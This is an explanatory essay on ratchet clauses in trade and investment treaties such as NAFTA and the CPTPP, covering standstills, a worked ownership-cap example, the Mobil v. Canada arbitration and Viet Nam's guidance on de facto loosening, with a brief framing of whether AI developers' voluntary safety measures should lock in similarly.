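# Ratchet clauses in trade and investment treaties, and whether AI developers' voluntary safety measures should lock in the same way

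## What is a ratchet clause, and what problem does it address?

A ratchet clause in a trade or investment agreement prevents a government that voluntarily loosens a restriction from tightening it again. The European Commission's explanatory page *Ratchet clause* gives the example of a cap on foreign ownership. A country promises its treaty partners that foreigners may own up to 30% of a domestic company, then voluntarily raises the cap to 40%. A ratchet clause would require it to keep the cap at 40% or higher, whereas otherwise it could return to the promised 30% at any time.

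Governments use ratchet clauses mostly in agreements on services and investment. Trade in goods is restricted by tariffs, which are easy to state as numbers and which negotiators can cut to zero on a timetable. Foreign banks and telephone companies are restricted by domestic laws, such as those that reserve licences for citizens, cap foreign ownership, or require directors to live in the country. Other ministries, not trade ministries, usually control these laws and change them for their own reasons. Much of the opening in services therefore happens outside trade negotiations, and a treaty without a ratchet does not lock it in.

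### What governments promise, and how they list the exceptions

Services agreements contain two main promises, market access and national treatment. Market access means that a government will not impose certain limits on how much foreign firms may supply or own. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty agreed in 1994, lists six such limits. Four are on quantity, one is on the supplier's legal form and one is on foreign equity (Amar Breckenridge, *GATS*, Trade Knowledge Exchange). National treatment means that a government will treat foreign investors or suppliers no worse than domestic ones in like circumstances. A law that limits foreigners' voting rights in a company, however much they have invested, would breach it (European Commission, *Services and investment in EU trade deals*, 2016). An ownership cap can fall under either promise.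 The GATS treats it as a market access limit, while later United States agreements leave it to national treatment (Latrille and Lee, *Services Rules in Regional Trade Agreements*, 2012).

Neither promise stops a government from raising capital requirements for banks or demanding better care for patients, as long as the rule is the same for domestic and foreign suppliers and sets no quota. The ratchet does not cover such rules, because they never needed an exemption from the treaty. A government that relaxes its capital rules for all banks may therefore tighten them again next year. The ownership cap does need an exemption, which makes it a non-conforming measure, meaning a law, rule or practice that would breach a treaty obligation if the treaty did not exempt it.

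Governments record their exemptions using either a positive or a negative list. With a positive list, a government names the sectors in which it accepts the obligations and the limits it wishes to keep within those sectors. Neither obligation applies to the sectors it leaves out. WTO members wrote their GATS commitments this way. With a negative list, the obligations apply to every sector unless the government has listed an exception in one of two annexes. Annex I lists the existing non-conforming measures that the country may keep, usually with a reference to the relevant law, and the ratchet applies to these measures. Annex II lists the sectors in which the country may keep restrictions or adopt new ones, even where it has none today, and the ratchet does not apply there.

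The European Union made no commitment on drinking water distribution in the GATS, so it needed no reservation to keep its freedom to set policy there. In its agreement with Canada, which uses a negative list, it needed an Annex II reservation to keep the same freedom. The European Commission concludes that either technique can give the same degree of opening. This seems right for a government that knows exactly what it wants to protect, but if officials forget a sector, a negative list opens it while a positive list leaves it closed. In the working paper *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services* (2013), Adlung and Mamdouh, two members of the WTO's services division, acknowledge that a government may bind more than it intended in this way, because some ministries have never thought of their sector as a matter for trade treaties.

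### The gap between promise and practice

The bound level is the most restrictive treatment the treaty allows, and the applied level is the treatment foreigners receive. In services the two can differ widely. Adlung and Mamdouh cite estimates by Ingo Borchert, Batshur Gootiiz and Aaditya Mattoo that GATS commitments were about 2.3 times more restrictive than the regimes governments applied. The ratio dates from 2011 and depends on how restrictions are scored, so the finding that commitments were more restrictive is more reliable than the exact figure.

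The gap began in the Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986 to 1993), when negotiators had to write rules for services from scratch and had little time left to open markets. Most governments promised less openness than they already allowed, and many later opened further without updating their commitments. The GATS provided for new rounds of negotiation. The first began in 2000 and soon became part of the wider Doha Round, where members submitted 71 initial offers and 31 revised ones. Had every offer taken effect, commitments would still have been 1.9 times more restrictive than practice. None took effect, because the round stalled in 2008 over a safeguard mechanism for agriculture.

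If a country's law lets foreign investors own 40% of a company but its treaty guarantees only 30%, an investor who buys 40% has no market access commitment covering the last ten percentage points. Breckenridge describes this gap as the scope for policy reversal, and says that the services provisions of regional agreements have largely been devoted to reducing it. Governments could renegotiate every few years to write the newer, looser rules into the treaty. But Latrille and Lee report, on evidence they call anecdotal, that in many cases parties do not carry out treaty provisions on future negotiations or regular meetings. Under a ratchet clause, a government that loosens its law is automatically bound to the new level, without renegotiation.

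### Rollback, standstill and ratchet

Negotiators have other ways to deal with the same gap, and the ownership example separates them well.

Rollback is a promise to loosen a restriction in the future. A country that caps foreign ownership at 30% today might commit in the treaty to allow 40% within five years. After that deadline, it must allow 40% even if it no longer wants to. Adlung and Mamdouh call such promises phase-in commitments and stress that they are as binding as any others. They were rare in the 1993 schedules, but more than half of the schedules from the 1997 telecommunications talks contain them, as do nearly all the schedules of countries that had recently joined the WTO when Adlung and Mamdouh wrote.

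A standstill is a rule that a listed restriction may not become tighter than it was when the treaty took effect. The country may raise its limit from 30% to 40% and lower it back to 30% as often as it wishes, but it may not go down to 29%. A standstill therefore removes the gap on the first day but lets a new one open later. South Korea included a standstill in its GATS schedule for financial services, with a reference date of 31 August 1997, and some 30 WTO members have used a common template for financial services that also contains one.

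Under a ratchet, the minimum rises each time the country loosens its rule. After the change to 40%, the country cannot go back to 30%, or even to 35%, because the treaty compares each change with the rule immediately before it. If the country later allows 50%, it must allow at least 50% from then on. The European Commission notes that this lock applies only towards treaty partners. In principle the government could still hold investors from everywhere else to 30%, though most governments avoid the trouble of running two ownership regimes side by side.

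Under rollback, the country negotiated the 40% and presumably got something in return. Under a ratchet, the government loosened its cap for domestic reasons and acquired a duty to foreigners as a by-product, without any bargaining. A government that never changes its cap never has to allow more than 30%, so the added burden falls entirely on those that loosen, and some of them may loosen less as a result. A ratchet could especially discourage experiments, because a ministry that is unsure about 40% can try it under a standstill and retreat if it goes badly, whereas under a ratchet it could not go back. Negotiators have faced a similar problem even with standstills, which, according to Adlung and Mamdouh, normally come with reservations for certain measures, such as those a government introduced only on trial.

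### Where the clause came from and how far it has spread

Adlung and Mamdouh count ratcheting among the oldest concepts in the multilateral trading system. They trace it to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, the postwar treaty on trade in goods. Governments applied that treaty through a provisional protocol, which required them to follow a large part of it "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation", so old laws that conflicted with the rules could survive. In 1984 a GATT dispute panel ruled on a United States law known as the manufacturing clause, and Adlung and Mamdouh take its report to confirm that the protocol worked both as a standstill and as what people now call a ratchet. The protocol's text supports this reading, because it excused only existing laws, and once a government has softened a law, the harsher version no longer exists.

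The ratchet clause in its present form came with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect between Canada, Mexico and the United States in 1994 and also pioneered the negative list. Latrille and Lee sorted 80 services agreements that governments had notified to the WTO by November 2010. They found that 32 followed NAFTA, and they list standstill and ratchet obligations among this group's common features. Another 29 followed the GATS and generally have neither obligation. The remaining 19 were hybrids or had their own design, including seven modelled on the European Community's founding treaty. Of the 80 agreements, 39 used a negative list and 30 used a positive one.

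Thirty-two is therefore a rough count of the agreements with a ratchet at that date. It may be too high, because a feature common to a family of agreements can be missing from some of them, or too low, because some of the 19 others may have had the clause too. The regional pattern is clearer. All 32 had at least one party from the Americas, and in 18 of them every party was from the Americas. The GATS model dominated in Asia, where Japan, for example, used it in seven of its ten agreements. Latrille and Lee attribute this pattern more to region and negotiating tradition than to wealth.

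The pattern has since loosened. The European Union had mostly used positive lists with partners outside Europe, but it accepted negative lists with Canada and then Japan, according to the European Commission's *Positive and negative listing*. Both treaties include a ratchet. So does the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which took effect among Pacific Rim countries in 2018. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership has been in force since 2022 between China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the countries of Southeast Asia. It applies a ratchet even to positive-list sectors that a government has marked for future liberalisation.

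A ratchet does not require a negative list, although treaties usually combine the two. Members of the African Continental Free Trade Area will open services by positive list. Echandi's World Bank study for the area, *Techniques to Enable Gradual Liberalization*, draws on earlier African treaties to argue that standstill and ratchet are technically compatible with such negotiations. Adlung and Mamdouh likewise saw no technical reason why a member's GATS schedule could not contain a ratchet, although none did in 2013.

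It is harder to say how much a ratchet clause covers in a given treaty. Latrille and Lee write that negative-list agreements have almost always liberalised more in practice. Adlung and Mamdouh doubt that the format is the cause and attribute the results to political will. Both could be right if governments that already want to liberalise are the ones that choose negative lists. Adlung and Mamdouh also point out that in its agreements with Bahrain, Chile, Morocco and Singapore, the United States reserved the right, across all sectors, to adopt or maintain any measure consistent with its market access obligations under the GATS. A reservation that wide leaves very little for a ratchet on market access to bind. A country can sign a treaty with a ratchet clause and still exempt most of its sensitive sectors from it, so counting clauses probably overstates how much liberalisation they lock in.

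AI companies can also do more than they have promised. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its safety framework is the published document that sets out which risks it tests for and which safeguards it will apply. Suppose the framework promises outside testers two weeks with each new model, and the company gives them four. The extra two weeks are over-performance, which means a safety measure that a developer takes although neither its safety framework nor the law requires it. The company can go back to two weeks with the next model without breaking a promise, just as a country without a ratchet clause can go back to 30%. A ratchet clause closes this gap in trade treaties, and the question is whether AI developers' over-performance should become binding in the same way.

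## How does the wording turn a loosening into an obligation?

NAFTA and the CPTPP both create their ratchets through an exemption rather than a general ban on reversing a loosening. Each treaty imposes a general duty of equal treatment but exempts certain old restrictions. Whenever a government relaxes one of those restrictions, the exemption narrows. If the government then tightens the restriction again, the tightening falls outside the exemption and the general duty applies.

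### The exemption and its limits

Article 1 of the CPTPP, as given in the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2018), incorporates almost all of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which governments signed in 2016 but never brought into force. The investment ratchet is therefore in Article 9.12(1) of the TPP, and Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* gives the clause in full.

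Article 9.12(1) sets aside four obligations: national treatment; most-favoured-nation treatment, the duty to treat investors from one treaty partner no worse than investors from any other country; a ban on performance requirements such as local-content quotas; and a rule against reserving senior management posts for people of a particular nationality.

Subparagraph (a) exempts "existing" non-conforming measures from them. The treaty defines "existing" as in effect on the date the treaty itself took effect, so a restriction introduced later cannot qualify. Central and regional governments must also have listed the measure in Annex I. The treaty defines "measure" broadly, to include procedures and practices as well as laws.

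Subparagraph (b) extends the exemption to the "continuation or prompt renewal" of such a measure. Without this provision, a country whose listed law expires every five years would lose the exemption at the first expiry. Article 9.12 sets no deadline in days for a "prompt" renewal. If a government lets a listed law lapse and brings it back years later, the revived law is probably a new measure, with no exemption.

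Under subparagraph (c), an amendment keeps the exemption "to the extent that" it does not decrease the measure's conformity with the four obligations, compared with the measure "as it existed immediately before the amendment". This comparison creates the ratchet, because each loosening produces a new version of the measure, and the next amendment must conform at least as well as that version to keep the exemption.

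If the clause named the date of entry into force instead, it would be a standstill, because every amendment would be compared with the same original version of the measure. The CPTPP also contains a clause of this kind, in an annex that gave Viet Nam three years before the full ratchet applied to it. The wording of the two clauses is otherwise nearly identical.

The comparison covers only conformity with the listed obligations, so a rule that becomes stricter for nationals and foreigners alike still passes on national treatment. The comparison does not apply to Annex II sectors, as the notes published by Global Affairs Canada confirm.

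### How NAFTA's clauses differ

NAFTA, which a successor agreement has replaced, used the formula in three chapters. Global Affairs Canada's *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)* has it in Article 1108 for investment, Article 1206 for cross-border services and Article 1409 for financial services. The seven words are identical in all three articles, but the surrounding text differs.

Article 1108 of NAFTA protects amendments that do not decrease conformity with Articles 1102, 1103, 1106 "and" 1107, while the CPTPP joins its list with "or". If a single amendment lowered a cap on foreign ownership but also dropped a nationality rule for managers, a government could try to argue under NAFTA that conformity with the obligations taken together had not fallen. That argument looks weak, and it would be even harder to make under the CPTPP, where a decrease in conformity with any one obligation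 is enough to lose the protection.

The services clauses differ more in reach. NAFTA's Article 1206 applied the ratchet to national treatment, most-favoured-nation treatment and local presence (the rule that a foreign supplier need not open an office or live in the country). It did not cover quotas that limit domestic and foreign suppliers alike. Under Global Affairs Canada's text of Article 1207, governments only had to list such quotas, notify new ones above the local level, and try at least every two years to negotiate their removal. The CPTPP's services chapter has a market access obligation, and the Annex I notes published by Global Affairs Canada include it among the obligations from which a listed measure may be exempt. Article 10.7, the services counterpart of Article 9.12, can therefore lock in the loosening of a quota that NAFTA's ratchet would not have covered.

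The World Trade Institute's *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)* (1992) shows a separate schedule for financial services, Annex VII. The ratchet applied to Section A, while Section B worked more like Annex II. The same text also includes a ratchet for discriminatory taxes, under which an amendment must not decrease conformity "at the time of the amendment". This slightly different wording probably has the same effect, since the tax provision in force at that moment is the one the government is changing.

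### A 49% cap over four dates

Suppose the CPTPP takes effect for a country in 2019. The country caps foreign ownership of port operators at 49% and lists the cap in Annex I. Its own nationals may own 100%, so the cap treats foreigners worse and needs an exemption. Article 1102(4) of NAFTA explicitly barred rules of this kind by prohibiting any requirement that nationals hold a minimum share of a company's equity.

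In 2019, subparagraph (a) exempts the whole cap. An investor from another CPTPP country who wants 55% has no claim when the government refuses.

In 2021, the government raises the cap to 65%. The amendment increases conformity, so subparagraph (c) exempts it, and the government may still refuse anyone who wants more than 65%. But the version "immediately before" any later amendment is now a 65% cap, whether or not the government intended to bind itself or knew that it had.

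In 2023, a new government cuts the cap to 60%. This would be lawful under a standstill, because 60% is still more generous than the original 49%. But the ratchet's baseline is now 65%, so the amendment decreases conformity.

The words "to the extent that" determine how much of the new cap is in breach. Stakes above 65% were closed to foreigners before the amendment and remain closed, so the exemption survives for them. Stakes above 60% and up to 65% were open and the government has closed them, so the exemption fails for those stakes only. An investor who wants 63% can therefore rely on national treatment, while one who wants 80% cannot. Without "to the extent that", an investor could argue that the whole amendment had lost its exemption. If the argument succeeded, lowering the cap by five points would leave the country unable to enforce any cap.

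In 2025, the government abolishes the percentage cap. Foreigners, but not nationals, must now obtain a licence to own more than 25% of a port operator. The ministry grants the licence if the purchase serves the national interest.

The licensing rule can be exempt only if it is an amendment to the listed law, because a new measure did not exist in 2019. If it is a new measure, the whole rule would breach national treatment, even for stakes above 65%, where it is less restrictive for foreigners than the old ban. Article 9.12 does not define "amendment". The government would be wise to write the test into the listed law instead of passing a separate statute, though a tribunal might consider the substance of the change and not just its form.

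If the licence test does count as an amendment, a tribunal has to compare it with a percentage limit. Foreigners were banned from holding stakes above 65% and can now apply for approval, so the exemption covers those stakes. They had a right to stakes between 25% and 60% but now need approval, so the exemption fails there. This is true even if the ministry approves everyone, because nationals do not need permission. The government might reply that the new system is more open overall. The clause does not expressly rule out such offsetting, but the phrase "to the extent that" weighs against it, since it allows one amendment to be partly exempt and partly in breach.

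The text has a gap for the remaining stakes, those between 60% and 65%. The version immediately before the licence test was the 60% cap, which was itself partly in breach. On a literal reading, a government could tighten unlawfully, wait, amend again, and have the second amendment judged against the lower level, which would defeat the purpose of the clause. The better reading, though the drafters did not write it down, is that the exemption never covered the cut from 65% to 60%, so the binding level stayed at 65% throughout.

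### Why the published schedule goes out of date

Annex I will still list the port cap as 49% in 2025. According to the *Annex I Explanatory Notes* from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, a law cited in the schedule means that law as it stood when the treaty took effect. Later loosenings bind the country without appearing there. The country can't correct its entry alone, because Article 9.12(7) makes any change to the schedule subject to Article 30.2, the treaty's amendment procedure, which requires the other parties' agreement.

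NAFTA's drafters foresaw the problem, at least for services. Article 1209 required the Free Trade Commission, the treaty's joint governing body, to set up procedures for governments to give notice of amendments and record them in their schedules.

Unless the parties agree to change an entry, the binding level can only move towards openness, so the schedule can make a country look freer to restrict than it is, but never less free. An investor who relies on the 49% may never learn that it has a claim. The official who drafts the cut to 60% may check the same page and conclude that there are eleven points to spare. To find the true level, both would need to know how the domestic law has changed since 2019.

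The entry can mislead on the first day as well. Listing a law also covers any subordinate measure, such as a regulation, that a government adopts under that law and consistently with it, even if the entry doesn't name the measure. The Organization of American States' copy of the *North American Free Trade Agreement* has the same rule, and its reach was at issue in *Mobil v. Canada*, an arbitration over spending requirements for oil companies. Under the NAFTA notes, a commitment to phase out a restriction prevails over every other part of an entry, and the cited law normally prevails over the summary beside it.

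Subparagraph (a) exempts local governments' existing measures without requiring them to be listed. Subparagraphs (b) and (c) refer back to everything in (a), so the ratchet applies to local governments too. A city that let only nationals own taxi firms in 2019, and later let foreigners own half, cannot return to the old rule. Negotiators did not have to list every by-law in every member country, but anyone who wants to prove a breach must reconstruct the old by-law from the city's own records.

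States and provinces fall in between. NAFTA exempted their measures for two years, after which the measures had to be listed to stay exempt. The CPTPP has no such grace period. It lets a government request consultations when another country's regional measure creates a material impediment to investment, but the two governments are only required to talk and consider further steps.

### Who can enforce it

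Another CPTPP government can take the port country to a panel under the treaty's dispute settlement chapter without waiting for one of its investors to lose money. If the panel finds a breach and the country does not comply, the usual sanction in trade treaties is retaliation. Under NAFTA's financial services chapter, for example, if a breach affected only financial services, the complaining country could suspend benefits only in that sector. A trading partner may well decide that a dispute is not worth pursuing over five percentage points of a port operator.

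Investors can also bring claims themselves, before a tribunal that normally has three arbitrators. Under the CPTPP, an investor must first request consultations and wait six months, give at least 90 days' notice of the claim, and file within three and a half years of learning of the breach and the loss. When governments revived the TPP without the United States, they suspended claims based on investment contracts and authorisations. Investors can still bring claims for breaches of the investment chapter's main obligations, including national treatment, and these include claims for breach of the ratchet.

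A company that supplies services across a border without investing in the other country has no equivalent route. NAFTA's Articles 1116 and 1117 allowed claims for breaches of the investment chapter and of a few rules on monopolies and state enterprises, but not for breaches of the services chapter. If a government retightened a services restriction in breach of Article 1206, the supplier had to persuade its own government to act.

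Even an investor who wins under the CPTPP cannot get the 65% cap back. The tribunal can award only money or the return of property, and the government may pay instead of returning the property. The tribunal also cannot suspend the measure while the case runs. The port country could lose, pay and keep its 60% cap, though each further investor with a loss could bring a new claim.

The compensation owed depends heavily on whether anyone had used the looser rule. An investor who bought 65% in 2022 and must sell down to 60% has a measurable loss. One who had hoped to buy 63% can recover only the losses it proves it sustained in the attempt, perhaps little more than legal fees and due diligence. A state can therefore reverse a loosening that foreigners have never used without owing investors much, although the loosening is just as binding under the treaty.

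Governments also kept some control over how tribunals read the annexes. If the port country argues that Annex I covers its cap, it can require the tribunal to refer the question to the CPTPP Commission, on which the member governments sit. The Commission's answer binds the tribunal, but if it doesn't answer within 90 days, the tribunal decides. Australia, Canada, Mexico and New Zealand went further and exempted decisions under their foreign investment screening regimes from both investor arbitration and state-to-state panels. With the same exemption, the port country could refuse a licence in 2025 without facing a challenge to the refusal, though the licensing rule itself would arguably remain open to one.

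### The ways out

The port country could ask the other members to agree to a 60% entry in its schedule, but because it needs their agreement, they can ask for something in return. It could also redesign the rule so that no exemption is needed. A 60% limit on any single shareholder, national or foreign, would not on its face breach national treatment, but it would also bind domestic owners, whom the government may have wanted to protect.

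Exceptions offer governments only limited help. The CPTPP's general exceptions, for purposes such as public health, cover the services chapter but not the investment chapter. Article 9.16, on health and the environment, protects only measures "otherwise consistent with this Chapter", so it cannot justify a cap that breaches national treatment. A separate exception for national security might apply to ports if the government could make that case. Banking provides a clearer example of an exception that works. NAFTA's Article 1410 allowed reasonable measures for prudential reasons, such as protecting depositors. When a government raised that defence against an investor, a committee of financial officials from the member countries had the first chance to decide whether it was valid, and its decision bound the tribunal.

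A CPTPP member's last option is to withdraw from the agreement by written notice, which takes effect after six months unless the parties agree on a different period. *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020), published in the Canada Gazette, the Canadian government's official journal, also gives six months. The treaty remains in force among the other members. A country cannot withdraw from the ratchet alone, so the port country would have to give up everything else it had gained from the agreement to recover its freedom over five percentage points of equity.

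## Does leniency in practice count as a loosening?

The port country changed its law each time it moved its ownership cap, so an investor could look up the previous rule. Governments also loosen restrictions without changing the law. A ministry may license a 60% stake when the law caps stakes at 49%, or a regulator may ask for far less than its statute allows. Both are de facto loosening, which is treatment by licence or practice that is more favourable than the listed measure requires. If de facto loosening counts under a ratchet, a government can lose the power to return to stricter treatment even though it never changed the law.

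A NAFTA tribunal dealt with a version of this question in *Mobil Investments and Murphy Oil v. Canada* and split two to one. The dissenting arbitrator thought no tribunal had faced the point before.

### Local research spending off Newfoundland

In 1985 Canada and the province of Newfoundland agreed on how to manage the oil off the province's coast and share the revenue. The federal Accord Act of 1987 made the agreement law. Under the Act, a company cannot develop an offshore field until a regulator, the Canada-Newfoundland Offshore Petroleum Board, has approved its benefits plan. The plan must ensure spending in the province on research and development, education and training, but the Act does not set an amount. NAFTA's Article 1106 prohibited governments from requiring investors to buy local services, so Canada listed the Act in Annex I, with no end date.

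The case concerned two fields, Hibernia, which cost about $5.8 billion, and Terra Nova, which cost about $3 billion. The Board approved Hibernia's benefits plan years before NAFTA took effect in 1994, and Terra Nova's in 1997. The plans contained many principles and few detailed commitments, according to ABlawg's *From Regulatory Chill to Regulatory Concussion*, a comment on the case from the University of Calgary's law faculty. Both plans left the operators largely free to decide what to spend. The arbitrator Philippe Sands wrote in his *Partial Dissenting Opinion* that the sums they spent were quite significant at first and then dropped sharply over the years.

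In November 2004 the Board responded with new guidelines that based spending targets on Statistics Canada's figures for average research spending in the industry. An operator that fell short had to pay the difference into the Board's fund, and the Board made compliance a condition of the permit to produce oil. By Sands's account, this brought payments back to their earlier level. The operators challenged the guidelines in the Newfoundland courts and lost. Mobil and Murphy Oil, American companies with stakes in both fields, had meanwhile begun a NAFTA arbitration in 2007, claiming about C$66 million.

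The Board had used only a small part of its wide discretion and had recorded this in formal approvals. "Leniency" could wrongly suggest that it had ignored breaches of a stricter rule, but the Act contained no figure for anyone to breach.

### How the majority reached its decision

The tribunal ruled on liability in May 2012. All three arbitrators agreed that the guidelines required the companies to buy local services, which Article 1106 prohibits. Canada had argued that research was not a "service" and that the companies could do the work in-house, but the tribunal thought that in practice they would have to spend the money locally.

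The arbitrators also agreed to reject the companies' other claim, under Article 1105, which guarantees foreign investors a minimum standard of treatment. Mobil and Murphy Oil argued that Canada owed them stable rules and had defeated their legitimate expectations. The tribunal replied that Article 1105 does not protect investors against regulatory change. A clear promise that had induced the companies to invest would have been relevant, but nobody had made one. The years of lenient treatment therefore did not protect the companies under Article 1105.

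The remaining question was whether Canada's reservation covered the 2004 guidelines. Under the notes to NAFTA's Annex I, a listed law includes any subordinate measure "under the authority of and consistent with the measure". The Accord Act clearly authorized the guidelines, but the arbitrators disagreed about what the guidelines had to be consistent with.

Canada argued that the guidelines had to be consistent only with the Act, and that its own courts had already found that they were. The majority agreed that consistency under Canadian law was necessary but held that it was not sufficient. It started from the word "includes". If the listed measure includes its subordinate measures, then the Hibernia and Terra Nova plans, and the Board's decisions approving them, had become part of "the measure". The guidelines therefore had to be consistent with the Act and the old plans together.

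The majority then compared the old regime with the new one on four points: the method for calculating spending, the phases of a project that the duty covered, the amounts, and the degree of oversight. It objected to the Board's combination of targets taken from industry averages with no link to what these projects needed, substantially higher required spending, and new requirements for reporting and approval in advance. In its view, this was "a fundamentally different approach to compliance", which left the regime more at odds with Article 1106 than before. The majority did not object to a new method as such, to higher spending in itself, or to extending the duty from exploration to development and production, and it declined to draw a line at any particular amount.

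This gives later regulators little help. In its note on the decision, *Requiring foreign investors to spend specific amounts in R&D violates NAFTA*, the law firm Norton Rose Group regretted that the majority offered no specific guidance on how to establish consistency in future cases.

### Why Sands disagreed

Sands would have compared the guidelines with the Act alone, and on that comparison Canada would have won. His main argument was that NAFTA's ratchet clause withholds the exemption from amendments that decrease conformity, whereas the note on subordinate measures requires only that they be adopted under the authority of "the measure" and be consistent with it. He concluded that the drafters had included a ratchet for amendments but not for subordinate measures, and reported that all three NAFTA governments confirmed this was deliberate. He also objected that the majority gave "the measure"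 two meanings within a single phrase, testing authority against the Act alone but consistency against the Act and the plans.

He was equally worried about how the rule would work in practice. Governments had to list the laws they were reserving, but not list or publish the subordinate measures under them. If each new subordinate measure changes the standard for the next, an investor cannot reliably find out what the standard is. His example was the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the United States had listed in Annex I. On the majority's approach, every new rule under the Act would apparently have to fit with all the earlier rules applied to the same activity.

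Old and new projects might also face different rules. The majority had looked at measures previously applied to Hibernia and Terra Nova, so those fields could be exempt from the full guidelines while a new field, with no earlier plan, could not. Sands found nothing in NAFTA to suggest that governments intended this difference.

Sands's reading seems to fit the text better. He conceded that the word "includes" in the note introduces a hint of uncertainty. But the note's more natural purpose is to extend the exemption to regulations and guidelines, which would otherwise be unprotected because the schedule does not name them. The majority read a provision that protects governments as also restraining them.

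The majority also had a reason beyond the wording. According to legal scholar Alexandre Genest's comments on the *Mobil v. Canada* page of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the majority feared that governments would avoid the ratchet by tightening rules through subordinate measures instead of amendments. This is a real risk with a law like the Accord Act, which leaves everything important to the regulator. Parliament would never need to amend it, so the ratchet would never apply. However, Canada had listed a law with no ceiling on spending, and the other governments had accepted a treaty that allowed this.

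The tribunal invited the United States and Mexico to say whether "the measure" included earlier subordinate measures. Both declined, although Mexico said that consistency was a question for Canadian law.

### Did the ruling create a one-way ratchet?

ABlawg's comment criticizes the majority for creating a one-way ratchet, in which a state that does not use its whole reservation may never recover the unused part. In its view, once the Board exercises one of its statutory powers, it must give up the others, and later guidelines have to fit within what remains. Genest likewise calls the result a second ratchet, in addition to the one the drafters wrote for amendments. Johnson (2013), in *Mobil v. Canada*, is more measured. She agrees that the majority narrowed Canada's reservation in a way that states had not foreseen, but she notes the majority's caveat that consistency with earlier subordinate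 measures might not always be required, depending on the facts and on what those measures said. She also thinks the dissent makes the decision less persuasive.

The majority's holding is narrower than the picture of the box suggests. It did not apply the ratchet clause, since neither side had argued that the guidelines were an amendment to the Act. It also left room for some tightening. If a country under a true ratchet has raised its ownership cap to 65%, cutting it to 64% is a breach. But a moderate increase in required research spending could well have passed the majority's test, and it would then have become part of the measure against which the tribunal judged the next increase. A regulator might therefore tighten in steps, which a true ratchet never allows. How far it could go is unclear, because the older plans would presumably stay in the comparison too.

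The critics are right, though, that the rule works in only one direction. The majority objected to the guidelines because they increased the burden. Lighter guidelines would have passed easily, and would then have counted against the Board the next time it tried to require more.

Terra Nova supports their case better than Hibernia does. Hibernia's plan was already in place when NAFTA took effect, so holding Canada to it looks more like a standstill. The Board approved Terra Nova's plan three years later, and this reduced what it could demand from that project afterwards, even though the treaty, the Act and the reservation had not changed. If the Board had written industry-average spending into the plan in 1997, the 2004 guidelines would have changed little for Terra Nova, and the companies would have had a much weaker claim.

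Some of the broader fears about *Mobil* go well beyond the facts. The majority compared the guidelines with written plans and formal decisions, not with the Board's informal practice. It did not hold that a regulator that fails to enforce a rule for ten years loses the right to enforce it. A regulator that writes its leniency into an approval therefore has more reason to worry about *Mobil* than one that just doesn't enforce the rule. That is an odd result if the aim is to encourage transparent regulation.

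### What Canada paid

The companies wanted compensation for extra spending up to 2036, when they expected Hibernia to stop producing. The majority would compensate only actual losses, because future losses depended on oil production, oil prices and the Board's decisions. To show an actual loss, the companies needed at least a firm obligation to pay and a call for the money. The majority described the guidelines as a continuing breach, so the companies could claim for later losses in new proceedings.

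In February 2015 the tribunal awarded C$13.893 million to Mobil and C$3.401 million to Murphy Oil, plus interest, for the years 2004 to 2012. The Government of Canada reports that each side paid its own costs. Together the two awards come to about a quarter of the original claim.

Past practice affected the compensation as well as the finding of breach. The tribunal measured the loss as the spending the guidelines required, minus what the companies would have spent in the ordinary course of business. A company can therefore claim more if it says it would have done less research voluntarily. Sands found it curious that the companies' own account of what they would have spent helped determine their compensation.

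In May 2015 Canada asked the Ontario Superior Court to set the award aside, arguing that the majority had exceeded its jurisdiction by not applying the reservation. The court dismissed the application in February 2016, and Canada paid that April. The dismissal does not show that the majority read Annex I correctly, since a tribunal can misread a treaty without exceeding its jurisdiction.

By the time Canada paid, Mobil had already begun a second arbitration over its continuing losses. In *Canada's Counter-Memorial* (2016), Canada replied that the first case barred the new claim under res judicata, which prevents a party from litigating the same claim twice. But the first tribunal had refused to compensate future losses partly because the companies could return once they had incurred them. If Canada were right, investors could recover the later costs of a continuing breach only if they could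 forecast them accurately in their first case.

Johnson suggested that governments that disliked the ruling could issue statements on how they understand such reservations, and could change the wording in future treaties. The CPTPP's Annex I kept the rule on subordinate measures, so a CPTPP tribunal could also have to choose between the majority's reading and Sands's.

### Viet Nam's warning about licences

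The Vietnamese government has taken a wider view of de facto loosening than the *Mobil* majority did. In May 2022 its Ministry of Industry and Trade wrote to every ministry and province about the CPTPP's ratchet, in *Lưu ý nguyên tắc Ratchet trong cam kết dịch vụ* (2022), Official Letter 2538/BCT-DB. The ministry explains that the ratchet, which it describes as a principle of not going backwards, had applied to Viet Nam since 14 January 2022, after a three-year deferral. It asks officials to take care when they write or amend laws, and also when they apply them or issue licences, to avoid disputes with foreign investors and suppliers.

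A footnote then explains what counts as an amendment. Officials amend a measure in law when they rewrite a legal document on terms more favourable than the country's commitment, and de facto when they grant a licence or take some other step on such terms. On this reading, a single licence from a provincial office could set a new minimum for the whole country.

Suppose a CPTPP country's law and its Annex I entry both cap foreign ownership of ports at 49%, but the ministry grants a Canadian investor a licence for 60%. A year later, the ministry refuses a Japanese investor's request for 60%, citing the law. Has the country broken the ratchet?

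The treaty defines "measure" to include practices, and the ratchet's baseline is the measure "as it existed", which need not mean the measure as written. If the ministry had approved 60% for every applicant over five years, the Japanese investor could argue with some force that the real cap was 60% and that the refusal had lowered it.

A single licence is much weaker evidence. The ratchet applies to an "amendment", and in ordinary usage an official doesn't amend a law by granting one licence. The treaty also exempts the "continuation" of a listed measure, and a ministry that refuses a 60% stake under a law with a 49% cap seems to be continuing that measure. To find a breach, a tribunal would have to treat granting the Canadian's licence as one amendment and refusing the Japanese investor as another.

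The answer also depends on whether domestic law allowed the licence. If the law lets the ministry make exceptions, the licence is just an application of the listed measure. If it does not, the ministry probably acted unlawfully, and an unlawful act by officials does not normally amend a statute.

The footnote also uses a different baseline from the treaty's. The ministry compares a licence with the country's commitment, while the treaty compares a measure with the one immediately before it. If the country had already raised its legal cap to 65%, a licence for 60% would exceed the 49% in the schedule without loosening the existing cap.

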